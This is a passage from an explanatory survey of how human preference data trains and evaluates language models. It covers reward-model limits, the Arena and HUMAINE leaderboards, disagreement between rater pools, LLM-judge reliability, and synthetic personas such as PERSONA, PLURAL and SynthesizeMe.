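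Wojtowicz and colleagues reduced the answers in Community Alignment to 15 interpretable features and estimated weights for each of 2,387 raters. They then calculated how each rater would fare under several shared models, compared with choosing between two answers at random. Some raters did worse than random under pooled RLHF, and also under a model that maximised average utility. The researchers could guarantee that nobody fell below a chosen floor, but the higher the floor, the more average utility fell. A small number of raters accounted for most of this loss. Those raters may have unusual tastes, but some of their weights may be poorly estimated, since the typical rater in the dataset made only 67 choices. The calculation also leaves out any preference that the 15 features miss.

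The 60 to 40 utility example shows what these rules would do if people chose almost perfectly and, for the rules that need them, the developer knew everyone's utilities:

| Rule | The 60 people | The 40 people | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the answer that wins (pooled RLHF or Nash learning) | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Follow a random rater each time | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Protect the worst-off group | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
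| Maximise average utility | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Give each person their own answer | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.72 |

Protecting the worst-off group means writing A 44% of the time. Compared with always writing B, this raises the utility of the 60 people by 0.04 and lowers that of the other 40 by 0.36. Many people would find that trade unreasonable, although the same rule would do a lot of good in the Pell Grant case. Personalized answers are best for everyone here, but they raise the concerns about manipulation and shared facts that make bounded personalization attractive.

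### Why a more powerful reward model doesn't settle it

A larger reward model can distinguish more answers, which might seem to solve the problem. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, show why it doesn't. They split a reward model's avoidable error into two parts:

avoidable error = information lost by the features + conflict that no single score can express

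Suppose a third of people rank three options A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with two thirds of the votes. A reward model whose features cannot distinguish A from C has to give both the same score, so it wrongly predicts an even split between them. Better features would let the model score A and C differently, but no scores can fit all three votes. To match a two-to-one vote, the winner's score must be ln 2 ≈ 0.69 higher than the loser's. The differences A − B, B − C and C − A would therefore have to add up to 2.08, but they always add up to zero.

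Dong and colleagues found the same pattern in synthetic data and in people's ratings of jokes and sushi. As they added features, the first kind of error fell and the second rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. They conclude that richer representations can hurt, but this goes too far. A model with extra features can reproduce the simpler model's scores by not using them, so its best possible fit to the population cannot be worse. In the example with A, B and C, the total error is the same before and after the improvement. Where the measured total rose, imperfect fitting was probably the cause. Their result does establish that better features can't remove the conflict itself.

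A reward model can also use extra capacity to memorise the data. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained reward models on 25 overlapping subsets of PRISM and of the English data in Community Alignment. Each comparison was in 20 of the subsets and missing from the other five. If models predict a choice well only when it was in their training data, they have memorised it instead of learning a rule that covers it.

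In PRISM, memorisation depended most on which of the 21 language models had written the answers. The reward models learned to favour the style of popular language models and had to memorise the cases in which a rater chose an unpopular model's answer. They also had to memorise many choices of very short answers, because their general rule favoured longer ones. A reward model can therefore correctly predict the choices of people with less common tastes in its training data without those choices affecting how it scores new answers.

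Verhoeven and colleagues found a similar pattern for one group in Community Alignment. The reward models were much worse at predicting unseen choices by raters whose education had ended at secondary school or earlier. Nearly all these raters had joined in a second wave of recruitment meant to include more people with less education. The researchers found no difference in the topics they discussed or in their English. The two waves may have differed in some other way, so the result doesn't prove that education shaped the choices, but it shows that recruiting an under-represented group may not be enough for a reward model to learn that group's preferences. Developers can check this by holding out some raters from each group and measuring how well the model predicts their choices.

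The main models in this study had only a billion parameters, though a smaller test with a larger model gave similar results. Each comparison was held out only five times, so individual estimates are noisy. The links between memorisation and features of the data aren't necessarily causal.

### When a better rule is enough

Changing the training method helps if the dataset captures differences between raters that pooling discards. This is most likely when each rater made many choices under a recorded ID. PRISM and Community Alignment meet that condition, so developers can look for groups of raters with similar preferences, fit weights for each person, or set a minimum for how well the model serves each person. HH-RLHF has no rater IDs. Developers can still use a distributional model to detect conflicts among its comparisons, but they can't trace those conflicts to particular raters and serve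 them separately.

A better method can't help if the relevant people never rated anything or the answer they wanted was never among the candidates. It also can't recover how much people care from one choice per person, or from many choices made with complete certainty. In these cases, the developer has to collect new data, such as numerical scores, stated preference strengths or repeated comparisons with a range of alternatives.

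Repeated choices can show what each person prefers, but weighing one person's gain against another's loss always requires an assumption about how their utilities compare. If someone chooses A over B 90% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula gives β × (difference in utility) ≈ 2.2, where β reflects how consistently they choose the option they prefer. That result could come from a careful person who cares a little or an erratic person who cares a lot. Gölz and colleagues avoid the problem by giving everyone the same β. Numerical scores have the same problem because people use scales differently.

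## Using human ratings to rank models and check automated judges

The Bradley-Terry formula can score whole models as well as single answers. Each comparison then counts as a match between the two models that wrote the answers, and the fitted scores rank the models. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, publishes the best-known ranking of this kind.

### From votes to a leaderboard

Visitors to Arena write their own prompts. As Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe it, a visitor can keep chatting with the two anonymous models until one seems better, then votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". Only then does the site reveal the models' names. The basic formula has no place for ties, so Arena counts each win twice and each tie as one win for either side, according to Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*. It then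 converts the scores to the Elo scale familiar from chess, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

expected share of votes = 1 / [1 + 10^(−lead/400)]

By 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) had collected 9.2 million votes on 427 text models. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, and the model in 15th place had 1,493. With a 34-point lead, the top model would be expected to win only 55% of votes against the fifteenth, counting each tie as half a win.

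Models in neighbouring ranks have even closer scores. The weekly table in 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) gives Gemini 4 Carbon a margin of error of 10 points, and second-placed Gemini 4 Argon 1,520 points with a margin of 5. These ranges overlap, so we can't tell from the votes which model is ahead. Arena therefore publishes a rank spread beside each rank, showing the best and worst places the margins allow.

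Arena's margins of error only account for chance variation in the kind of votes it already gets. Suppose 55% of Arena's voters prefer a blunt model to a warm one, while 60% of the public prefers the warm one. With millions of votes, Arena would almost certainly rank the blunt model first.

### Who votes, and on what

Chiang and colleagues expected Chatbot Arena's voters to be mainly hobbyists and researchers. Voters were unpaid and did not have to register (*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, 2023), so there was no record of their age, education or politics. Volunteers on a smaller Danish site did give personal details, which suggest a bias towards young, male AI professionals, probably because most of the publicity went out on channels for such people (*Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models*, 2024). Arena now reports more than 10 million monthly users, so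 its audience may have broadened since 2024.

Arena's prompts still look unusual. Arena classifies about a third of its text votes (3.1 million of 9.2 million) as software and IT services. When paid participants in the HUMAINE study chose their own topics, technology made up 8% of conversations. The two classifications differ, but a model that is good at code probably has an advantage on Arena that it would not have with the general public.

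Arena's operators also have to decide which preferences should count. LMSYS (2024), the research organisation that then ran the site, introduced "style control", which estimates how much voters favour longer answers, headings, bold type and lists, and removes that effect from the scores. This makes sense if formatting leads voters to overlook weak content, but it also removes a real preference of voters who find lists easier to read. Length and format were the most common apparent causes of disagreement in HelpSteer2, so the adjustment affects qualities on which people often differ.

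Careless votes can also change the rankings. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) replaced 10% of a set of Arena votes with random ones, and two of the three models it tracked moved five places. Chiang and colleagues had graduate students recheck 160 comparisons, looking up facts as they went. The students agreed with the original voters 73 to 83% of the time and with each other 79 to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to voters who missed factual errors. The check suggests that voters were reasonably careful, but agreement with Berkeley graduate students doesn't show whether the voters' tastes are typical.

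The same voters can judge the same models more harshly over time. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. In the 14 pairs with many votes in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. It also rose when they tracked the same voters by internet address. Yet in 2024 the stronger model's share of decisive votes stayed flat. Comparisons therefore seem more stable over time than judgments of whether an answer is good enough, and a rating of "acceptable" from 2023 may reflect a lower standard than one from 2024.

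### HUMAINE, a ranking with known raters

In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) built HUMAINE to see how a leaderboard looks when the raters are not self-selected in this way. They work for Prolific, which recruits study participants commercially and so has an interest in showing that recruitment matters. Arena has commercial interests too, since *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it earns its revenue from paid evaluations. Prolific has published the HUMAINE data, so others can check the results.

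The team recruited 23,404 people in the US and the UK, aiming for balanced numbers in 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or political affiliation. Each participant picked a topic and wrote at least three messages, which went to two unnamed models at the same time. The participant then chose a winner or a tie on each of five dimensions:

- task performance and reasoning
- communication style and presentation
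- how smoothly the model adapts to the conversation
- trust, ethics and safety
- the overall winner

The first four came from a pilot in which 514 people rated models on 30 qualities. Participants hardly distinguished between many of these qualities, so Petrova and colleagues merged those whose ratings rose and fell together.

To rank the 28 models, they extended the Bradley-Terry formula to allow for ties and for differences between groups:

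advantage of A over B = difference in general skill + difference in adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics

The adjustments stay close to zero unless the data support larger ones. The team then used census data to weight them by each group's share of the population. Suppose a model scores 0.3 above its general level among people under 35 and 0.3 below it among people over 55. In a sample with equal numbers of both, these adjustments cancel. If 30% of adults are under 35 and 40% are over 55, the model's score falls by 0.03. Like a quota, this weighting corrects only for the size of each group.

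Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first of the 28 models, with a 95.6% probability of being the best. The order of the other models depended on who was judging. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the US and tenth in the UK. A leaderboard with mostly young voters would have ranked it at or near the top.

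Shifts in rank can make small differences look large, because many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable. The data is also sparser than the number of participants suggests. Its 119,890 judgments cover about 24,000 comparisons, with five judgments each. That is only about 63 comparisons for each possible pair of models, before any division into groups. Some of the 2.8 places must be due to chance. But chance should also affect the ethnic and political rankings, so it less easily explains why age had a larger effect. The age effect is also compatible with the finding that demographics explain little of the difference between individual raters, since a small difference in average taste can reorder models that are nearly tied.

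Participants declared a tie on trust, ethics and safety 65% of the time, but on the overall winner only 10% of the time. The high rate of ties on trust doesn't show that the models are equally trustworthy, because more than 70% of the conversations were requests for information, which seldom give a model the chance to behave unethically. Petrova and colleagues recommend using special scenarios to assess these qualities.

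They also acknowledge that HUMAINE covers only two countries and leaves out gender and education. Because the formula adds separate effects for age, ethnicity and politics, it can miss preferences specific to a combination of these traits, such as those of older Black conservatives.

### Different verdicts, same ranking

HUMAINE, like PRISM, has only one rater per conversation, so it can't show whether two groups would choose differently between the same two answers. MultiPref, which covers six models, can show this because two ordinary crowd workers and two people screened for expertise judged each pair of answers. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) used these judgments to test what happens when a developer hires one pool of raters instead of the other.

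The two experts disagreed with each other on half of the comparisons, so an "expert majority" often depends on how the researcher breaks ties. Jha avoided this problem by focusing on the 2,885 comparisons on which the experts agreed among themselves and the crowd workers agreed among themselves. The two groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these, usually because one group saw a tie, and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. Yet both groups ranked the six models in the same order. Results were similar on MT-Bench, a set of test questions for which both its authors and recruited experts had compared answers. Those two groups gave different verdicts on 30.5% of 246 items and chose opposite winners on 8.5%, but again ranked the models in the same order.

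Rating errors alone could produce the 9.2%, so it doesn't prove that experts and crowd workers have different standards. If all four raters share the same stable preference but state it correctly only 80% of the time, as the repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggested, two pairs that each agree internally will choose opposite winners about 11% of the time. With 90% reliability, the figure is about 2%. A useful control would regroup the four raters into two mixed pairs, each with one expert and one crowd worker, and count how often those pairs contradict each other.

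Whatever their cause, opposite verdicts can cancel in a total. Imagine that experts compare models X and Y on 1,000 prompts and prefer X on 550. The crowd reverses 92 of these verdicts, 46 in each direction. X still wins 550. If the crowd instead turns 60 of X's wins into losses and only 32 of its losses into wins, X drops to 522. Only the imbalance between the two kinds of reversal reaches the leaderboard:

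change in X's win rate = (reversals in favour of X − reversals against X) / all comparisons

In MultiPref, switching from expert to crowd annotators changed the six models' win rates by −2.1 to +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Such changes can alter a ranking when the models' win rates are close.

### Why ten models are less safe than six

Two neighbours trade places if the difference between their changes exceeds the gap between them. Jha puts the standard deviation of that difference at 2.6 points and assumes that it follows a bell curve. For models spread evenly over the same range of win rates as the original six, the calculation then runs roughly as follows:

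| Models | Gap between neighbours | Chance that two given neighbours swap | Chance of at least one swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 6% | 1 − 0.94⁵ ≈ 0.27 |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 20% | 1 − 0.80⁹ ≈ 0.87 |

Jha's figures before this rounding are 0.28 and 0.86. With 20 models, the estimate is 0.9997. A longer list has smaller gaps and more neighbours that could swap.

These estimates assume that the models are evenly spaced, that each model's win rate changes independently, and that the changes are as large on other leaderboards as they were for these six models. Six values give only a rough idea of a standard deviation. Jha checked the 0.28 by repeatedly resampling the real comparisons, which changed the ranking 28% of the time, and treats the match as support for extending the calculation to longer lists. The match looks like a coincidence, because the real gaps were uneven (11.1,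 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points) and applying the same formula to them gives a chance of about 60%. Jha puts the chance for the closest pair alone at 38%. The 0.86 figure is therefore better treated as an illustration than as a measurement.

Huang and colleagues found that removing just 0.003% of the votes in an Arena dataset could change which model ranked first. They searched for the most influential votes, so random losses would do far less damage, but they also found that rankings are most fragile where scores are close. Arena's current top 15 are on average 2.4 points apart, which corresponds to about a third of a percentage point in expected votes. A different pool of voters would almost certainly reorder them, but it would be very unlikely to lift Granite 4.1 8B, a small model with 1,305 points, above Gemini 4 Carbon, which would be expected to win 78% of the votes between the two.

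A change in ranking can also be minor. In the ten-model example, the 0.86 includes a swap between eighth and ninth place, while the second model has about a 20% chance of overtaking the first.

### Which humans does a judge agree with?

The usual test of an LLM judge checks its verdicts item by item, so opposite errors cannot cancel out. Jha had three judges score samples of 2,500 MultiPref comparisons, showing them the answers in both orders. The table covers the items on which each judge gave the same verdict in both orders.

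| Judge | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 43.2% | 46.9% |

All three judges agreed more with the crowd, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. When Jha included the items on which a judge had contradicted itself, the differences shrank to between 2.2 and 4.3 points, and for two judges they could be due to chance.

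The reason for the lean is unclear. Jha speculates that the judges' makers trained them on crowd workers' preferences. The experts' verdicts may also be harder to match because the experts often disagreed with each other. Jha rejects noise as an explanation because the most consistent judge leaned least towards the crowd, but three judges are too few to rule it out. Other judges may lean the other way. In the check by Chiang and colleagues, GPT-4 matched Arena's voters 76% of the time and the graduate students 76 to 81% of the time.

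The testing procedure had a larger effect than the choice of raters. Swapping the order of the two answers reversed the judges' preferences on 24 to 45% of items. When Jha asked one judge for just a digit instead of a structured reply, it gave the same verdict only 47% of the time.

A single agreement rate can also hide a judge's poor agreement with one group. If a judge matches 80% of the choices of a group that supplied three quarters of the data, but only 50% of everyone else's, its overall agreement is 72.5%. It would match the smaller group's choices between two answers no more often than random guessing.

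### When one pool is enough

A single pool of raters is adequate for some decisions but risky for others.

| Use | Is one pool enough? |
|---|---|
| Separating clearly better models from weaker ones | Usually, if the gaps are much larger than the changes another pool would cause |
| Ordering models that are nearly level | No. Report a range of ranks and repeat the test with different raters |
| Choosing a model for a particular audience | Only if the raters come from that audience |
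| Training a reward model | Only if the model is meant to learn that pool's preferences |
| Approving an LLM judge | Only as a substitute for that pool |

For the first row, a rough threshold from Jha's data is 4.3 percentage points. Two models closer than about that had at least a 5% chance of switching order when the rater pool changed. But MultiPref's experts and crowd workers all came from Prolific, and raters recruited in different countries or through different channels could easily differ more than these did.

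Jha also expects reward models to inherit the disagreement between pools, but did not test this. A reward model learns from many similar comparisons, so random reversals should partly cancel out too, but a consistent difference, such as one pool's preference for long answers, will not.

The claim that an automated judge "agrees with humans 75% of the time" is incomplete. Readers need to know who the humans were, how the developer recruited them, how many rated each item and when. They also need to know what the prompts were, how the developer handled ties and split votes, and whether the developer tested the judge with the answers in both orders. The most useful addition is how often the humans agreed with one another on the same items. Agreement of 75% is excellent if two raters match each other 73% of the time and poor if they match 95% of the time. Where the developer knows the raters'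 backgrounds, the report should give each group's agreement rate and size.

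## Building synthetic personas to stand in for raters

To learn how different groups of people see a new model, a developer needs members of each group to read its answers. Existing ratings don't help much, because PRISM's participants judged models from 2023, and nobody can bring the same people back for every release. Many researchers therefore prompt a language model to give preferences as a synthetic persona, a profile that is either invented or based on survey data.

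Personas are cheaper than human raters. The PERSONA dataset contains 317,200 comparisons, produced without human raters. Collecting that many from people would cost about £48,000 at the wage PRISM paid, assuming one minute per comparison. *MetaPersona* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of constructing personas for a given task at under $0.50 with GPT-5.2.

Personas also make tests repeatable. A developer can show ten versions of a model to the same simulated population, whereas human raters drop out or, like Arena's voters, become harder to please. But if the developer switches to a newer language model to simulate the personas, the raters change even though their profiles stay the same.

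Researchers often don't specify whom their personas represent. *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 peer-reviewed persona studies. Only 35% discussed how representative the personas were, and 43% targeted an undifferentiated general population.

### Four sources for a profile

The easiest way to build personas is to ask a language model to invent them. *DeepPersona* (2025) describes a system that does this by filling in a large set of human attributes step by step. But detail doesn't guarantee variety. *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild* (2026) compared invented profiles with profiles based on what real users had written, and found that the invented ones clustered in a few nationalities and demographic groups. Wu and Bodhwani add that producing many different personas doesn't show how common each one is.

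**Population statistics.** NVIDIA's Nemotron-Personas, described in *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), bases its profiles on census and administrative statistics so that their mix of ages, regions and occupations resembles a real country's. These statistics determine the personas' demographics but not their preferences. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) samples 1,000 of these profiles and explicitly does not treat their attributes as true preferences.

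The kind of statistics matters too. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, build groups for many countries from published totals for single attributes, and estimate the size of each combination by multiplying:

share of group = share with attribute 1 × share with attribute 2 × …

If 20% of adults are over 65 and 30% have a degree, multiplying the two shares puts graduates over 65 at 6% of adults. But if only a fifth of adults over 65 have degrees, the true figure is 4%. Records of individual people avoid this error because they show which attributes occur together. Wu and colleagues accept the error because totals for each attribute are available almost everywhere, and they have a language model remove implausible combinations. They also generate several perspectives for each group so that it isn't represented by a single opinion.

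**Survey answers.** A profile can also come from one real respondent's answers about values or politics. *MPTA* (2025) builds its personas from such answers, and so do Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*. They gave 959 Americans a 57-item questionnaire that measures 19 values. They chose real profiles over synthetic ones so that every combination of priorities would belong to an actual person.

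**Past choices.** If a person has already compared some AI answers, a language model can try to infer their preferences and write them down. Of the four sources, only these comparisons contain judgments of AI answers.

### How PERSONA makes a preference

In *PERSONA*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) present the best-known dataset built on population statistics. They wanted a test of pluralistic alignment that anyone could rerun, and built it in six steps.

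1. They sampled attributes from the microdata of the American Community Survey, in which each record holds one real person's answers to the Census Bureau.
2. GPT-4 checked the profiles for contradictions and removed about 8.5% of them.
3. The researchers added personality scores, drawn at random using published frequencies, and quirks and mannerisms from a list they had written themselves. GPT-4 filled in open-ended attributes such as lifestyle. This produced 1,586 personas.
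4. For prompts, they started with the openings of PRISM's 8,011 conversations. They dropped those that were very short, contained no question or seemed uncontroversial to GPT-4, which left 3,868.
5. They matched personas with prompts at random, so that a model couldn't guess a persona's opinions from the topics it asked about. GPT-4 answered each prompt without seeing the persona.
6. GPT-4 then read the persona, criticised its own answer from that point of view and rewrote it. The dataset records the rewrite as the preferred answer and the original as the rejected one.

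With 200 pairs for each persona, that makes 317,200 pairs.

One of the published profiles is of a married, 73-year-old retired manager who was born in the Philippines and has an income of $178,900, all of which could be in a census record. She is also a liberal Democrat and a Christian, extremely extraverted, not very agreeable, and fond of gardening. The Census Bureau doesn't ask about these traits, but her politics probably affect how she judges an answer about immigration more than her income does. Added details can also distort a whole population. In simulated US elections, *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) found that the more of each profile a language model had written, the further the electorate moved to the left, until every state voted Democratic.

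Another published profile is a ten-year-old girl who is "too young to have political views". Because the matching is random, she too has preferences about controversial questions that adults asked.

No persona chose between two answers in any of these 317,200 cases. Castricato and colleagues assumed that each persona would prefer the answer rewritten for it. To test this, they had GPT-4 play the persona and choose, and it picked the rewrite 96% of the time. This shows that GPT-4 can recognise its own attempt to please a given persona. A more informative test would measure how often GPT-4 picks the same rewrite while playing a different persona. If it still does so 90% of the time, the rewrites are mostly just better answers, or shorter ones.

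Length is a concern because GPT-4's instructions for criticising an answer state, for every persona, that "the demographic prefers short answers" and will hate long ones. The instructions for the rewrite also require fewer tokens than the original. If GPT-4 complied, the preferred answer is the shorter one in nearly every pair, and a reward model could score almost perfectly on PERSONA by always choosing the shorter answer, without learning anything about the personas. The rule also prevents personas from differing in how long they like answers to be, although real raters often disagree about this.

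The pairs don't record disagreement directly either. About 80 personas share each training prompt, but each has its own rewrite, so no two of them judge the same two answers. To find out which answers divide the population, a developer needs a language model to play the personas again on shared pairs.

To see which attributes matter, Castricato and colleagues took personas with three attributes, added a fourth, and used kappa to measure how closely the choices before and after agreed. No single attribute dominated.

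The set of personas is more useful than the pairs because it lets researchers compare methods under identical conditions without recruiting people again for each method. In one experiment, several models answered 700 PRISM questions for randomly assigned personas, and a language model judged whether each answer still needed changes to suit its persona. When the models were given no information about the persona, about 5% of their answers needed no changes. The best method had the model first summarise the parts of the profile relevant to the question.

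### Eighty people playing a part

Castricato and colleagues also compared the language models with people. They recruited 80 participants through Prolific and had four people independently play each of 20 personas. The participants read ten questions, chose the answer they thought their persona would prefer, and explained why. The researchers told them to set aside their own preferences and warned that the person described might not exist.

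Agreement between GPT-4 and the participants was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8 on kappa, which is high for a subjective task. The values for single personas are rough, because with ten questions and two equally likely answers, one changed choice moves kappa by 0.2. The paper is inconsistent about which model did best, since it singles out GPT-4 for its high agreement but reports higher agreement for Llama 3 70B and Mistral Large.

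The larger problem is that the participants and GPT-4 were both guessing, from the same description, what such a person would say. Suppose 55% of retired, liberal, Philippine-born women prefer answer A to a question about immigration, and A is also the obvious guess from the profile. GPT-4 and every participant would choose A, so they would agree perfectly, yet the persona would be wrong about 45% of the women it describes. They would still agree perfectly if most of these women preferred B.

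The test therefore shows that GPT-4 can play a persona roughly as people expect. This is useful to developers checking whether a model adapts to a written description. The test gives no evidence that people who fit the description hold those preferences, because none of the 80 participants was required to fit it.

### PLURAL starts from what people said

*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) takes its values from real respondents to the Integrated Values Survey, which contains interviews with nationally representative samples totalling 156,658 people in 92 countries and territories. The survey's questions fall into 59 groups. The researchers kept the 41 about how people ought to behave or what is worth pursuing, and dropped those about facts or personal habits, such as whether elections are fair or how often someone attends religious services. They then drew 100 respondents from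 each of 20 countries, matching the national mix of sex, age and education.

One of these respondents is a Brazilian woman in her fifties who left school after lower secondary level and lives in a city of 100,000 to 500,000 people. The survey includes a question about joining unofficial strikes, and judging by the result, she opposed joining them. It took two stages to turn her record into a comparison.

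First, a language model received her demographic details, a group of related questions and her answers. It then wrote a realistic request for advice, one answer in line with her views and one that contradicted them. In the request, colleagues at a factory are planning an unofficial strike after two accidents in one month, and the user fears losing her job. Next, a model expanded both answers to the length of a normal chatbot reply. The preferred answer tells her not to join and to report the hazards through official channels. The rejected one argues that there is strength in numbers and that somebody has to take a stand.

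The survey supports less of this than it seems to. The woman may well have opposed unofficial strikes in general, but nobody asked her about a factory where people were getting hurt, and the injuries might have changed her mind. The preferred answer mainly cites the risk to her job and family, but her own reason could have been respect for the law. It also refers to "the position you've shared", although the user's request doesn't state one. The phrase is probably left over from the instructions for the second stage.

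The models wrote five such scenarios for each person and group of questions. Agarwal and colleagues report a total of about 500,000 comparisons, although 2,000 people, 41 groups and five scenarios make at most 410,000. They read 50 comparisons closely and found that 98% followed the respondent's survey answers. Some scenarios had errors in the setting, such as a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal.

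### How much of the survey survives

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether the conversion had blurred the differences between countries. They trained a simple classifier to guess a respondent's country, using 100 respondents each from India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. It was right 89.4% of the time from the original survey answers and 78.0% of the time from the PLURAL comparisons, compared with 20% for random guessing. For the comparisons, they used only the average difference between each person's preferred and rejected answers, to keep place names and other local details from revealing the country. Most of what distinguishes these countries in the survey therefore remains in the comparisons.

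As a second check, the researchers measured the spread within each country by calculating the distance between every two respondents, once in the survey and once in PLURAL. The two sets of distances differed by only about 5% of the average distance. This check would detect a dataset in which all Japanese respondents had become identical. It can't show that individuals kept their own views, because giving each respondent's comparisons to someone else in the same country would leave the set of distances unchanged.

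Next came training. For each of the five countries, the team used DPO to train a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on that country's comparisons, and tested it with a different framework called GLOBE. This rates societies on nine dimensions, such as assertiveness and avoidance of uncertainty, based on a survey of middle managers. Each copy responded to 900 everyday dilemmas, and GPT-5 Mini scored the responses from 1 to 7. The error is the average distance from the country's own scores:

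error = average over nine dimensions of |model's mean score − country's score|

Training reduced the error by between 15.7% in Japan and 27.7% in India, where it fell from 1.30 to 0.94 points. The survey answers clearly contributed to this. The same procedure reduced the error by 7.0% with Indian profiles from PersonaHub, a collection of synthetic personas, and by 18.1% with the same amount of PLURAL data.

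The improvement is less specific to each country than it looks from these numbers. The five countries' GLOBE profiles are 0.49 points apart on average, but the five trained models are only 0.09 points apart, so the models keep about 18% of the variation between countries. The Indian model must have moved at least 0.36 points from the original model to reduce its error by that much, so most of the change was probably common to all five models. Testing the Indian model against Japan's profile would show how much of the gain depends on Indian data.

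Agarwal and colleagues blame the training method more than the data, because supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers kept up to 30% of the variation. The error metric compares averages, so a model could score perfectly by giving every Indian user the same typically Indian answer, even though that would erase the diversity within India that PLURAL tries to preserve.

### Typical of a country or preferred by its people

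The researchers then recruited 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan to compare responses without knowing which model had written them. The probability of choosing the PLURAL-trained model over the original Llama was 0.66 overall. It was 0.72 in India, 0.71 in Japan and 0.58 in Brazil, though the result in Brazil could be due to chance. A comparison with a model trained on the Community Alignment data was possible only for India and Brazil. The PLURAL-trained model had a clear advantage in India (0.62) and none in Brazil (0.52).

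Participants judged which response was "more typical of values commonly held" in their country. This question suits a model of a national average, but people can recognise an answer as typical without preferring it. One Japanese participant wrote that Japanese society emphasises harmony, while they personally cared more about individual expression. Participants also judged which response fitted their own values, but Agarwal and colleagues leave those judgments out of their analysis because they consider the sample too small to estimate national tendencies from personal views.

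That caution is reasonable because 52 of the 68 Indian participants were under 30 and 53 were men. But it leaves open whether the people in the study would have preferred to use the new model. A young man in Delhi may also judge what is typically Indian by a stereotype of older or rural people.

The prompts were also unusual, since participants saw questions from the 36, out of 900, on which the two models' scores differed most. Choosing prompts this way makes a difference easier to detect in a small study without favouring either model in advance. In everyday use, many people would probably notice less of a difference, or none.

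Survey profiles can also steer a model without any conversion into comparisons. Poole and Jahanbakhsh multiply how important each value is to a person, relative to that person's average, by how relevant it is to the question:

priority = importance to the person × relevance to the question

A value's priority is how far it scores above the person's average, multiplied by its relevance to the question, which is 0, 0.5 or 1. If tradition is 0.4 points above someone's average and half relevant to a question about changing jobs, its priority is 0.2. The model receives only the two values with the highest priority. The values in its answers were closer to those in people's questionnaires than when it received their whole profile or their demographics. As in PERSONA, a few relevant facts were more useful than a full description. The evaluation again measured how well the answers expressed a person's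 values, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh state that they aren't trying to predict which answer the person would choose.

### Inferring a persona from choices

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that tries to predict choices, starting with a handful of comparisons from one person, often five to 15.

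1. A language model sees a prompt and two answers, guesses which one the person preferred, and explains why. The method throws away explanations that led to a wrong guess. It repeats this on different subsets of the comparisons and keeps the explanations that best help to predict other choices by the same person.
2. From these explanations, the model writes a short persona, for example of someone who likes structured answers and balanced perspectives.
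3. With the persona in hand, the model looks for the past choices that are most useful as examples. It then uses the persona and the examples to predict new choices.

The researchers tested this on 131 Arena users and 723 PRISM participants, using comparisons on which several LLM judges had disagreed. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B, where 50% is chance:

| What the model knew about the person | Arena | PRISM |
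|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.7% | 54.4% |
| Demographics | – | 53.9% |
| Written persona | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Selected past choices | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| Persona and past choices | 62.0% | 57.0% |

The margins of error are about four points for Arena and just over one for PRISM. Past choices helped the 70B model. The written persona had no measurable effect on it, alone or in combination, and demographics didn't help either. The persona was more useful for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

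An ordinary reward model with no information about individuals did better than any of these, at 71.5% and 63.5%, after training on thousands of other comparisons from the same two datasets. Knowing what Arena users like in general was therefore more useful for predicting one user's choice than having a profile of that user.

Ryan and colleagues also compared the personas with what PRISM's participants had written about their wishes before they started. GPT-4o-mini judged that the persona and the statement matched in 56% of cases, and in 46 to 47% when the researchers paired personas with random participants. The personas evidently contain something individual, but much of each one would fit almost anybody.

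Written profiles did better in Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*. There, Gemini 1.5 Pro summarised a rater's past ratings as a description of their values, and a second model used the description to predict further ratings. The researchers calculated how much of the useful information the summary kept:

share kept = improvement in prediction from the profile / improvement from the ratings themselves

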